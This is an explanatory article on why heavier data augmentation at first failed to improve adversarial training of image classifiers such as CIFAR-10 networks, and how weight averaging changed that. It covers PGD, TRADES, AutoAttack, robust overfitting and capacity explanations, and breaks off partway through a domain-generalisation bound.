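# Data augmentation in adversarial training: why it first failed and how weight averaging made it work

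## What are adversarial training, robust overfitting and data augmentation?

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that a person can barely see and that an attacker has chosen to make the classifier answer wrongly. Data augmentation is an older technique for training classifiers of any kind. The developer alters each training image at random, for instance by shifting it or covering part of it, so that the network rarely receives the same input twice. Augmentation helps ordinary image classifiers, and researchers expected it to help adversarially trained ones too, but in 2020 three groups found almost no benefit. A year later, researchers at DeepMind got a clear benefit from the same augmentations by averaging the network's weights during training.

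Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

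$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image with label $y$, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ is the loss, and $\delta$ is a perturbation from the allowed set $S$. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack.

The set $S$ defines which perturbations the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the usual choice is an $\ell_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 colour values in an image at once, each by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The other common choice is an $\ell_2$ bound, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation and so permits larger changes when they are concentrated on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10 this limit is usually 128/255, with pixel values rescaled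 to run from 0 to 1.

Finding the exact worst perturbation of a deep network is computationally intractable, so adversarial training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the bound and takes several steps of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

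For each colour value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves each value by $\alpha$ in that direction, and then projects the result back into $S$. For the $\ell_\infty$ bound, projection is clipping. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2/255 and a colour value starts 3/255 above its original, with a positive gradient at every step. It rises to 5/255 above the original, then 7/255, then 9/255, which the projection cuts back to the bound of 8/255.

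Each training step runs this attack on a small batch of images, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues justified the procedure by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an inner maximum also gives a descent direction for the min-max problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Their evidence that the procedure still works came from experiments in which PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended at very similar loss values, and the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. Adversarial training is slower than standard training because every update needs several extra passes through the network.

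A widely used variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and the attacked prediction. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, write its loss for one image as

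$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. With a penalty weight of 1, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.0% clean and 44.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising the weight to 5 moved the figures to 81.7% and 50.6%.

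### Why the attack matters to the score

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because an image counts as correctly classified if the attack fails on it, even though a better attack might succeed. Mądry and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 network against attacks of increasing strength, with the same bound on perturbation size. Its accuracy was 56.1% against one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

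More steps do not always fix the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's decisions. One network in their survey kept 79.7% accuracy against an improved PGD that used the cross-entropy, but 40.2% against their full set of attacks.

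That set is AutoAttack, which later work adopted as the standard test. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the output scores does not affect, aimed at particular wrong classes;
- FAB, which seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

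An image counts as correctly classified only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. For all but one, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores depends on the model, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the network of Mądry and colleagues dropped from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, while a 2020 defence by Zhang and Xu dropped from 68.7% to 36.45%, which reversed their ranking. Gowal and colleagues had one model that scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under stronger attacks, while another lost only about one point between 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. The gains researchers claim for augmentation are often between one and three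 points, and changing the attack can easily shift a score by that much. PGD scores are still useful for tracking one model through training, where the attack stays the same and speed matters.

DeepMind's papers often report robust accuracy against a mixture of attacks from AutoAttack and another attack, MultiTargeted. For the largest CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues trained without extra data, robust accuracy was 57.14% against the mixture and 57.20% against AutoAttack, so the two tests gave nearly the same result, at least in that case.

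### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Developers usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because test accuracy tends to keep improving, or at least not fall, even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training behaves differently. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, training a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150.

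Just after the first drop, robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% under 10-step PGD. It then declined for the rest of training, ending at 48.6%, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. This pattern is called robust overfitting. Clean test accuracy did not reveal this, since it was 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked and 86.6% at the end of training.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In the table, "best" is the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), and "final" is its average over the last five epochs. All rows are for $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks.

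| Dataset | Network | Bound | Best | Final | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The networks and bounds differ, so the size of the fall does not cleanly rank the datasets. The ImageNet row also deserves less weight because Rice and colleagues continued training a model that another group had released, its accuracy swung widely from epoch to epoch, and its clean accuracy collapsed along with its robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the fall was smaller under the $\ell_2$ bound, from 71.6% to 68.9%.

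TRADES also overfit when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, and its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves, but with the same decline and a lower peak. A network twice as wide had a higher peak (58.2%) and a higher final value (51.2%), but still lost seven points.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a weak one-step attack becomes robust to that attack alone. Testing the network with a stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting. Robust overfitting appears even under the attack used in training, but only on images outside the training set.

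The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images as a validation set, measures robust accuracy on them during training, and keeps the checkpoint with the highest score. Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the Wide ResNet. Their chosen checkpoint had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. A small validation set is therefore enough to reach nearly the peak accuracy, and the peak is not just the luckiest of many noisy test measurements.

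Under the same 20-step attack, plain adversarial training reached 57.7% accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES, also from an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent algorithmic gains. Gowal and colleagues later disagreed in part. They measured 51.9% for TRADES and 50.8% for plain adversarial training, using early stopping for both and stronger attacks. That advantage of about one point is still much smaller than the eight points that plain adversarial training can lose by running too long. A new technique therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline before anyone can credit it with making networks more robust.

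### What each augmentation does

In adversarial training, PGD perturbs the image after it has been augmented. The augmentations below differ in how they change the pixels and whether they change the label.

**Pad-and-crop** is the light augmentation that nearly all CIFAR-10 experiments use, including the baselines. The developer adds a 4-pixel border on every side, which makes the image 40 by 40, and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 window. A random left-right flip usually follows. The window has 81 possible positions, so with flips one photograph yields 162 slightly different inputs, all with the same label.

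**Cutout** blanks a square patch at a random position, as if an object were blocking part of the scene. A 16 by 16 pixel patch that lies entirely inside the image hides a quarter of it. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise the cat from what remains.

**MixUp** blends two whole images, and their labels, in one random proportion $\lambda$:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

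If a cat image and a dog image are blended with $\lambda = 0.75$, a colour value of 200 in the cat image and 80 in the dog image becomes 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 80 = 170. The blend looks like a double exposure, and its label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. The developer draws a new $\lambda$ each time from a probability distribution with a setting $\alpha$ (unrelated to the step size of PGD). A small $\alpha$ mostly gives blends dominated by one image, and a large $\alpha$ gives more even ones.

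**CutMix** also combines two images, but without blending their pixels. It replaces a rectangular patch of one image with the corresponding patch of another and weights the two labels by area. If a 16 by 16 patch of the dog image replaces part of the cat image, it covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, so the label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. This is the same label as in the MixUp example, but here the rest of the cat image is unchanged.

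**AutoAugment** and **RandAugment** apply short sequences of operations such as rotation, shearing and changes of brightness or contrast. An image of a cat might be tilted by ten degrees and have its colours washed out, but it keeps the label "cat". AutoAugment takes its sequences from a policy that an automatic search found to work well for ordinary training. RandAugment skips this search and draws a fixed number of operations at random, applying them all at the same strength.

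Researchers had good reasons to expect these techniques to reduce robust overfitting. A network that overfits has learned peculiarities of its training images, and augmentation makes those images more numerous and varied. Cutout and MixUp had already reduced overfitting in ordinary training. MixUp also encourages a network's predictions to change gradually between training images, which sounds close to what robustness requires. Rice and colleagues also pointed to a 2018 argument by Ludwig Schmidt and others that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones. If so, an easy way to multiply the data should help more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

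### Weight averaging

Weight averaging leaves both the images and the attack alone. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, keep a second copy of the network's weights, $\theta'$, and update it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training continues on $\theta$ as usual, and the developer uses $\theta'$ when testing the network. The decay rate $\tau$ is slightly below 1. Rebuffi and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.999$, so each step moves the average $\theta'$ one thousandth of the way towards the current weights $\theta$.

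## What happened when Cutout and MixUp were first tried?

Four groups added Cutout, MixUp and similar augmentations to adversarial training in 2019 and 2020, and found little or no gain in robust accuracy over an early-stopped network trained with pad-and-crop alone. A fifth group reported that mixing images helped, but the gain was in clean accuracy. These first attempts did not average the network's weights.

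### Two trials in 2019

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, added 500,000 images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They took the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large collection of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. For comparison, they also tried Cutout and AutoAugment on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled images alone, because heavy augmentation can compete with adding unlabelled images in ordinary training with few labels. They used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard width, and the robust loss from TRADES.

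Carmon and colleagues found that Cutout and MixUp gave "essentially no improvements" over the same training without them. The extra images raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES model under the same PGD attack. They also report that the training settings they used with the extra images failed on CIFAR-10 alone because the network overfitted. Rice and colleagues described this problem systematically a year later.

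The favourable report was *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019). They trained on blends of unperturbed images and on blends of images they had already attacked, whereas in the 2020 tests of MixUp, the images were attacked after blending. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.57% to 87.68%. Adding the blends raised it to 93.55% but left robust accuracy about the same.

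### The comparison by Rice and colleagues

Rice and colleagues ran the most detailed test, as part of a search for alternatives to early stopping. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using 10-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255 for both training and testing. For each remedy they tried a range of settings and reported the best one. They varied the side of Cutout's blanked square from 2 to 20 pixels and MixUp's $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 2.0.

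Rice and colleagues also tested two classical penalties on large weights. An $\ell_1$ penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and an $\ell_2$ penalty adds the sum of their squares. These penalties are unrelated to the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ bounds on an attack. Finally, they added the 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues, which made up half of every training batch.

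The table below shows robust accuracy, converted from the robust error reported in the preprint. "Best" and "final" mean the same as in the earlier table, except that the final score for early stopping comes from the checkpoint that did best on the validation images. The last column gives clean accuracy at the best checkpoint.

| Method | Final | Best | Fall (points) | Clean, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
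| Early stopping only | 53.1% | 53.3% | 0.2 | 81.8% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 4.4 | 84.6% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% | 8.8 | 85.1% |
| Cutout, 14-pixel square | 51.2% | 53.3% | 2.1 | 83.6% |
| MixUp, $\alpha = 1.4$ | 50.9% | 53.7% | 2.8 | 81.0% |
| 500,000 extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% | 6.9 | 82.8% |

The preprint is inconsistent about the final error in the $\ell_2$ row. Its main table gives a final robust error of 55.2%, but misprints the difference between final and best error as 55.2 instead of 8.8. A fuller table in the appendix has the correct difference but a final error of 51.4%, which would mean a robust accuracy of 48.6% and a fall of only five points. The text repeats 55.2%, but it also describes $\ell_2$ as the better of the two penalties, which is true only if the final error was 51.4%. With either figure, the $\ell_2$ penalty did much worse at the end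 of training than early stopping did.

Whether Cutout and MixUp helped depends on whether one compares the best checkpoints or the last ones. Without either, a ResNet-18 trained to the end falls far more than two or three points from its peak robust accuracy. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) later repeated this experiment in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* and measured a peak of 52.8% and a last-epoch score of 44.4%. They used 20-step PGD, which is slightly stronger, but even allowing for that, Cutout and MixUp raised last-epoch robust accuracy by about six points.

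Cutout and MixUp did little or nothing to raise peak robust accuracy, so they added almost no benefit when training was stopped early. The best checkpoint with Cutout had exactly the same robust accuracy as the best checkpoint without it, and MixUp's best was 0.4 points higher. The augmentations did reduce the fall in robust accuracy late in training, but early stopping already avoids that fall and also saves the compute for the remaining epochs.

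MixUp's 0.4-point gain is too small to count as an exception. Its robust accuracy varied more from epoch to epoch than Cutout's, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over the last five epochs compared with 0.8. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate accuracy, and Rice and colleagues picked the highest score on the test set. They also found that dropping the learning rate to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of 0.01, raised the plain network's best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%, a larger gain than MixUp's.

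The failure is more convincing because it occurred across a range of settings, which rules out a poor choice of square size or $\alpha$ as the cause. With every size of Cutout square, robust accuracy declined late in training. Larger squares made the decline gentler, but beyond 14 pixels the final score got worse again. With MixUp, robust accuracy was noisy but kept improving over training, so MixUp partly prevented robust overfitting, but it still ended about two points below early stopping. Its final clean accuracy was also poor, at 76.7% on average.

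The weight penalties show the same problem in a more extreme form. When Rice and colleagues made them strong enough, robust accuracy was nearly identical on the training and test images, but it was low on both. A method can remove robust overfitting by preventing the network from learning much, so a smaller gap between training and test scores is not evidence of a better network.

Only the extra images clearly raised the peak, by 6.5 points. Their final average was only 52.9%, which Rice and colleagues attribute to large swings between epochs, covering almost ten points even after training had converged. The smoothed curve was fairly flat, but early stopping still helped by avoiding ending on a bad epoch. Each epoch with the extra images took as much computation as two ordinary ones, so the comparison with Cutout and MixUp is not quite equal.

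### A repeat, and tests of other augmentations

Wu and colleagues used the settings that worked best for Rice and colleagues, a 14-pixel square for Cutout and $\alpha = 1.4$ for MixUp, on the same type of network. They trained for 200 epochs against 10-step PGD and tested every checkpoint with 20-step PGD. Neither the two augmentations nor the two weight penalties beat the plain network with early stopping, which reached 52.8%.

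Their own technique, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), did beat it. AWP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images. At each training step, it shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss on the current batch, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. With AWP, the best checkpoint reached 55.4% and the last one 54.7%, averaged over five training runs with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

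AWP scored more than two points above 53% with the same ResNet-18 and the same 50,000 training images. This shows that about 53% was not the most the network could reach with that data, so a limit of that kind cannot explain why Cutout and MixUp failed to improve on it.

Gowal and colleagues cited the finding by Rice and colleagues that Cutout and MixUp are not very effective in adversarial training, and tried other augmentations instead of retesting these two. They tested AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix (which blends several differently altered versions of one image) and a scheme that randomly changes colours. This scheme has a 20% chance of turning an image grey and can also shift its colours by an adjustable amount, called jitter.

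They trained a Wide ResNet of the same size as the one Carmon and colleagues used, with early stopping based on separate validation images, and tested it with the mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted attacks. The last column of the table gives the results of training with the 500,000 extra images.

| Augmentation | Clean | Robust | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 84.85% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
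| AutoAugment | 86.24% | 50.37% | 56.57% |
| RandAugment | 85.01% | 47.37% | 52.48% |
| AugMix | 82.05% | 50.12% | 56.62% |
| Pad-and-crop, flips, random grey | 84.29% | 51.49% | 58.70% |
| The same with strong jitter (0.5) | 83.43% | 49.51% | 57.20% |

AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix all lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more when the extra images were used. Without those images, AutoAugment and AugMix lowered it only slightly. Gowal and colleagues trained the pad-and-crop baseline ten times and found a spread of 0.23 points, so chance could explain part of AutoAugment's 0.43-point deficit, but not RandAugment's deficit of 3.4 points. The comparison slightly favours the augmentations, because Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each one and kept the network with the better validation score.

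AutoAugment also raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while robust accuracy fell slightly. This is weak evidence, because clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points between baseline runs, but it fits Carmon and colleagues' finding that improving clean accuracy doesn't necessarily improve robustness.

Turning some images grey, a mild augmentation, did improve early-stopped robust accuracy, by 0.69 points without the extra images and 0.29 with them. The gain disappeared as the colour jitter grew stronger, and at the highest strength robust accuracy was two points lower than with random grey alone.

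### How far the negative results reach

Much of this evidence comes from the small ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues noted that a Wide ResNet does about 3.5 points better in the same setting, and a larger network might have more capacity to learn from varied images. But network size cannot fully explain the lack of improvement, since Carmon and colleagues got no benefit from Cutout on a Wide ResNet. MixUp had only been tested in this way on the small network, and none of the four groups reported testing CutMix.

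A more serious gap is that Rice and colleagues tested augmentation with the same 200 epochs and learning-rate schedule as plain adversarial training. A network that sees harder and more varied images may need longer to fit them, and MixUp's robust accuracy was still improving as training went on. Gowal and colleagues tried 400 epochs, but with pad-and-crop, where robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 50.16%. That result is weak evidence of how a network with MixUp would have performed.

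Rice and colleagues tuned Cutout and MixUp specifically for adversarial training, but Gowal and colleagues ran AutoAugment, RandAugment and AugMix with their default settings, which other researchers had chosen for ordinary training, mostly on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues said that these techniques would need more tuning to compete with pad-and-crop. Their table is therefore good evidence against using the default settings, but much weaker evidence against the techniques themselves.

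The use of PGD to measure robustness is a less likely reason that Cutout and MixUp seemed not to help. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a plain adversarially trained Wide ResNet did score 56.1% under 20-step PGD and only 52.6% under AutoAttack. But this gap could have hidden a real benefit of Cutout or MixUp only if the augmented networks lost clearly less accuracy than the plain one under the stronger attack. None of the early papers reported such a pattern, and the augmentations that Gowal and colleagues tested with stronger attacks did no better.

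Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how weight averaging affects robustness, and they seem not to have used it in their own augmentation runs either. The baseline for those runs has the same scores, 84.85% clean and 50.80% robust accuracy, as the network they list as having no weight averaging. In a separate experiment with pad-and-crop, weight averaging with a decay rate of 0.999 raised robust accuracy to 52.21%.

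The same paper tested heavier augmentation and weight averaging separately, but not together. Gowal and colleagues changed one thing at a time and then combined the changes that had helped, a method that misses any change that helps only in combination with another. Heavier augmentation had lowered the score by itself, so they left it out of the final recipe, which included TRADES, weight averaging, a larger network and a different activation function (the simple nonlinear function inside each layer).

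## Why did heavier augmentation not help by itself?

Light augmentation helps adversarial training. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 without weight averaging, it reached 42.27% robust accuracy with no augmentation and 53.66% with pad-and-crop. Heavier augmentations such as Cutout, MixUp and AutoAugment add little beyond pad-and-crop. Researchers have offered four explanations: heavier augmentation regularises the network by the wrong amount, the network lacks the capacity to fit the altered images, the altered images differ too much from the test images, or the alterations destroy fine detail needed for robustness.

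### Too little or too much regularisation

A regulariser is anything that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. Rebuffi and colleagues explain MixUp's weak results by saying that it fails in one of two ways, depending on its parameter $\alpha$. Larger values of $\alpha$ give more even blends.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained the Wide ResNet with several values of $\alpha$, without weight averaging, and tracked its robust accuracy under 40-step PGD during training. When $\alpha$ was too close to 0, the network still overfitted. When $\alpha$ was large, robust accuracy no longer declined late in training, but the network underfitted (it did not learn even the training images well) and its robust accuracy stayed low.

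This would explain why, in tests by Rice and colleagues, MixUp reduced the late decline but did not clearly raise the peak. Early stopping already avoids that decline, so any underfitting that MixUp causes would do harm without a benefit to offset it.

But pad-and-crop is also a regulariser, and it raised robust accuracy by eleven points even in networks that Rebuffi and colleagues had stopped early. So augmentation can do more than postpone overfitting. The trade-off between overfitting and underfitting describes MixUp's results well, but it doesn't explain why no intermediate setting gave a similar gain on top of pad-and-crop.

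### Limited capacity

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, looked for the point at which an augmentation becomes too strong. They defined the hardness of an augmentation as a ratio:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{R(M,\,D)}{R(M,\,D')}$$

Here $M$ is a network trained adversarially without augmentation, $D$ is the test set, $D'$ is the same set augmented, and $R$ is robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. The paper's network had a robust accuracy of 46.93% on $D$. If rotating the images lowered this to 30%, the rotation would have a hardness of 46.93 / 30 = 1.56.

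They adapted the measure from *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020), which studied 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet in ordinary training. Affinity is a network's accuracy on augmented validation images minus its accuracy on the unaltered ones, so an augmentation with high affinity has low hardness. Diversity is the network's final training loss with the augmentation, since varied images are harder to fit. Neither affinity nor diversity predicted test accuracy well alone, but together they did.

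Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that, among augmentations of equal diversity, those with higher affinity were consistently better. Excessive hardness is therefore a problem in ordinary training too. Li and Spratling nevertheless cite this work as a recommendation to increase both hardness and diversity, and conclude that adversarial training needs fundamentally different augmentations. Adversarial training probably differs only in degree on this point.

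#### The hardness experiments

Li and Spratling tested 12 transformations:

- horizontal and vertical shearing;
- horizontal and vertical shifting;
- rotation;
- changes of colour, sharpness, brightness and contrast;
- solarising, which inverts all colour values above a threshold;
- Cutout;
- Cropshift, their own variant of pad-and-crop, which cuts out a region of the image and moves it elsewhere in the frame.

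They adjusted the strength of each transformation to give seven levels of hardness, from 1.04 to 3.12. Network $M$ kept about 45% robust accuracy on the altered images at the lowest level and about 15% at the highest. Rotation angles ranged from 3 to 31 degrees, and Cutout squares from 3 to 18 pixels wide. Colour and sharpness changes reached only three of the seven levels.

To keep diversity constant, Li and Spratling fixed the position of the Cutout square throughout training, and did the same with the region that Cropshift cuts and moves. They trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet with only the standard width, altered each training image with probability one half, and averaged the results over five runs.

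Robust overfitting became milder as hardness increased, but the accuracies at the end of training went through three phases. At the lowest levels, a few transformations raised both clean and robust accuracy, as Cropshift did at levels 1 and 2. At higher levels, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy kept rising. Beyond a certain hardness, both fell.

Both accuracies fell in Li and Spratling's tests of combined augmentations. They started with flips and pad-and-crop, added a small or a larger Cutout square, and then tried AutoAugment and TrivialAugment (a similar scheme that needs no search), each together with Cutout. They measured robustness with AutoAttack because PGD overstated it for networks trained with AutoAugment. The combinations became more diverse as well as harder, but Li and Spratling argue that greater diversity can't have caused the decline, since it raised both accuracies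 in their other tests.

The proposed explanation is that the network runs out of capacity. An adversarially trained network has to fit its training images and also keep its predictions stable when an attacker changes the pixels. With mild augmentation, it can do both and benefits from the variety. With harder augmentation, it can no longer fit all the images, so clean accuracy falls, but the reduction in overfitting still outweighs this drop. If the augmentation gets harder still, the drop in accuracy eventually outweighs the benefit.

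Shifting and colour changes did not follow the pattern. At level 3, neither improved robust accuracy over training without augmentation, and shifting showed no steady trend at the other levels. Li and Spratling suggest that shifting a CIFAR-10 image mostly removes background, because the object is usually in the centre, and that the colour change at level 3 turns images almost grey and so reduces their variety. They conclude that their measure is flawed because an augmentation can make test images easier to attack without making training images harder to fit.

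#### The diversity experiments

Li and Spratling varied diversity in three ways while keeping average hardness about the same. They first varied the number of transformations. They selected some or all of a pool of ten, which excluded Cutout and Cropshift, and applied one of the selected transformations at random to each image. With a larger selection, the network overfitted less and finished with higher clean and robust accuracy. The effect was stronger for harder transformations.

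A small Cutout square can go in hundreds of places on a photograph, whereas a rotation by a fixed angle can only go left or right. Li and Spratling then compared a square that moved from image to image with one that stayed in the same place throughout training, and did the same with Cropshift. At nearly every level of hardness, the moving version greatly reduced overfitting and raised final clean and robust accuracy.

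The remaining test kept the average strength constant but widened its range, from level 4 every time to any level between 1 and 7. The wider range improved robust accuracy for rotation and for the fixed-position versions of Cutout and Cropshift, but made no clear difference for the other transformations. Clean accuracy rose for almost all of them.

These experiments suggest a gap in the earlier searches. Rice and colleagues varied the size of the Cutout square and MixUp's $\alpha$, which mainly changes how hard the augmentation is, but did not look for augmentations with more variety at the same hardness. However, most of Li and Spratling's hardness and diversity results are for the end of training, where any reduction in robust overfitting raises the score, so they are weaker evidence about whether an augmentation can improve on early stopping.

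#### Comparing a small and a larger network

If capacity is the limit, the same augmentation should do better on a larger network. Li and Spratling tested this with the narrow Wide ResNet and a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that has many more weights than the narrow network. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without weight averaging. They chose the best checkpoint by its PGD score, so the final checkpoint can score higher under AutoAttack than the "best" one.

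| Augmentation | Narrow Wide ResNet, best | Final | PreActResNet-18, best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 45.11% | 43.84% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 45.22% | 44.43% | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 45.10% | 44.49% | 49.73% | 48.09% |
| AutoAugment with Cutout | 42.62% | 43.28% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment with Cutout | 42.06% | 41.92% | 48.83% | 48.62% |

At the best checkpoint, the narrow network did 2.5 points worse with AutoAugment, while the larger one did 0.9 points better. Li and Spratling also tuned the size of the Cutout square for each network and found that 8 pixels worked best on the narrow network and 20 on the larger one. Both results fit the capacity explanation. But the narrow network also overfitted much less with pad-and-crop, losing 1.3 points by the end of training compared with 5.7 for the larger one. Heavier augmentation therefore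 had less overfitting to prevent in the narrow network.

On the PreActResNet-18, all four augmentations beat pad-and-crop by 0.6 to 1.5 points at their best checkpoints. That is more than Rice and colleagues found for Cutout and MixUp on a similar network. The smaller gains could be chance, since the pad-and-crop score had a standard deviation of 0.57 points over three runs. CutMix had the largest gain, but Li and Spratling trained it for longer than the others.

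Later papers generally accept that network capacity matters. *AROID* (2023), which presents a method for choosing augmentations during training, repeats the warning that robust accuracy falls once the images are harder than the network can fit. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that robust accuracy depends on network size and design much more than ordinary accuracy does. Neither statement reports a new test of heavier augmentation.

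The capacity explanation fits MixUp less well. If capacity were the limit, a larger network should tolerate stronger blending. Rice and colleagues found $\alpha = 1.4$ best on a ResNet-18. On a much larger Wide ResNet, Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust accuracy under strong attacks kept falling as $\alpha$ increased, and that 0.2 worked best with averaged weights. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups used different losses, attacks and training lengths.

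### Differences between training and test images

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, treat augmentation as a problem of domain generalisation, in which a network learns from one kind of data and has to work on another. The network trains on augmented images, but the test images are ordinary photographs. Addepalli and colleagues use a bound that Shai Ben-David and others published in 2010:

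$$\epsilon_t(f) \;\le\; \epsilon_s(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}}(s,t) + \lambda$$

The left-hand side, $\epsilon_t(f)$, is the error of network $f$ on the target data $t$, here the test images. The bound limits it by the sum of three terms:

- $\epsilon_s(f)$ is the error on new examples of the source data $s$, here augmented images. More varied training images reduce overfitting and so lower this term.
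- $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{F}\Delta\mathcal{F}}(s,t)$ measures how far apart the two kinds of data are for networks of a given family $\mathcal{F}$. Take any two networks from the family and count how often they disagree, first on augmented images and then on test images. The term is the largest difference between these two rates that any pair of networks can produce. Heavy augmentation raises it.
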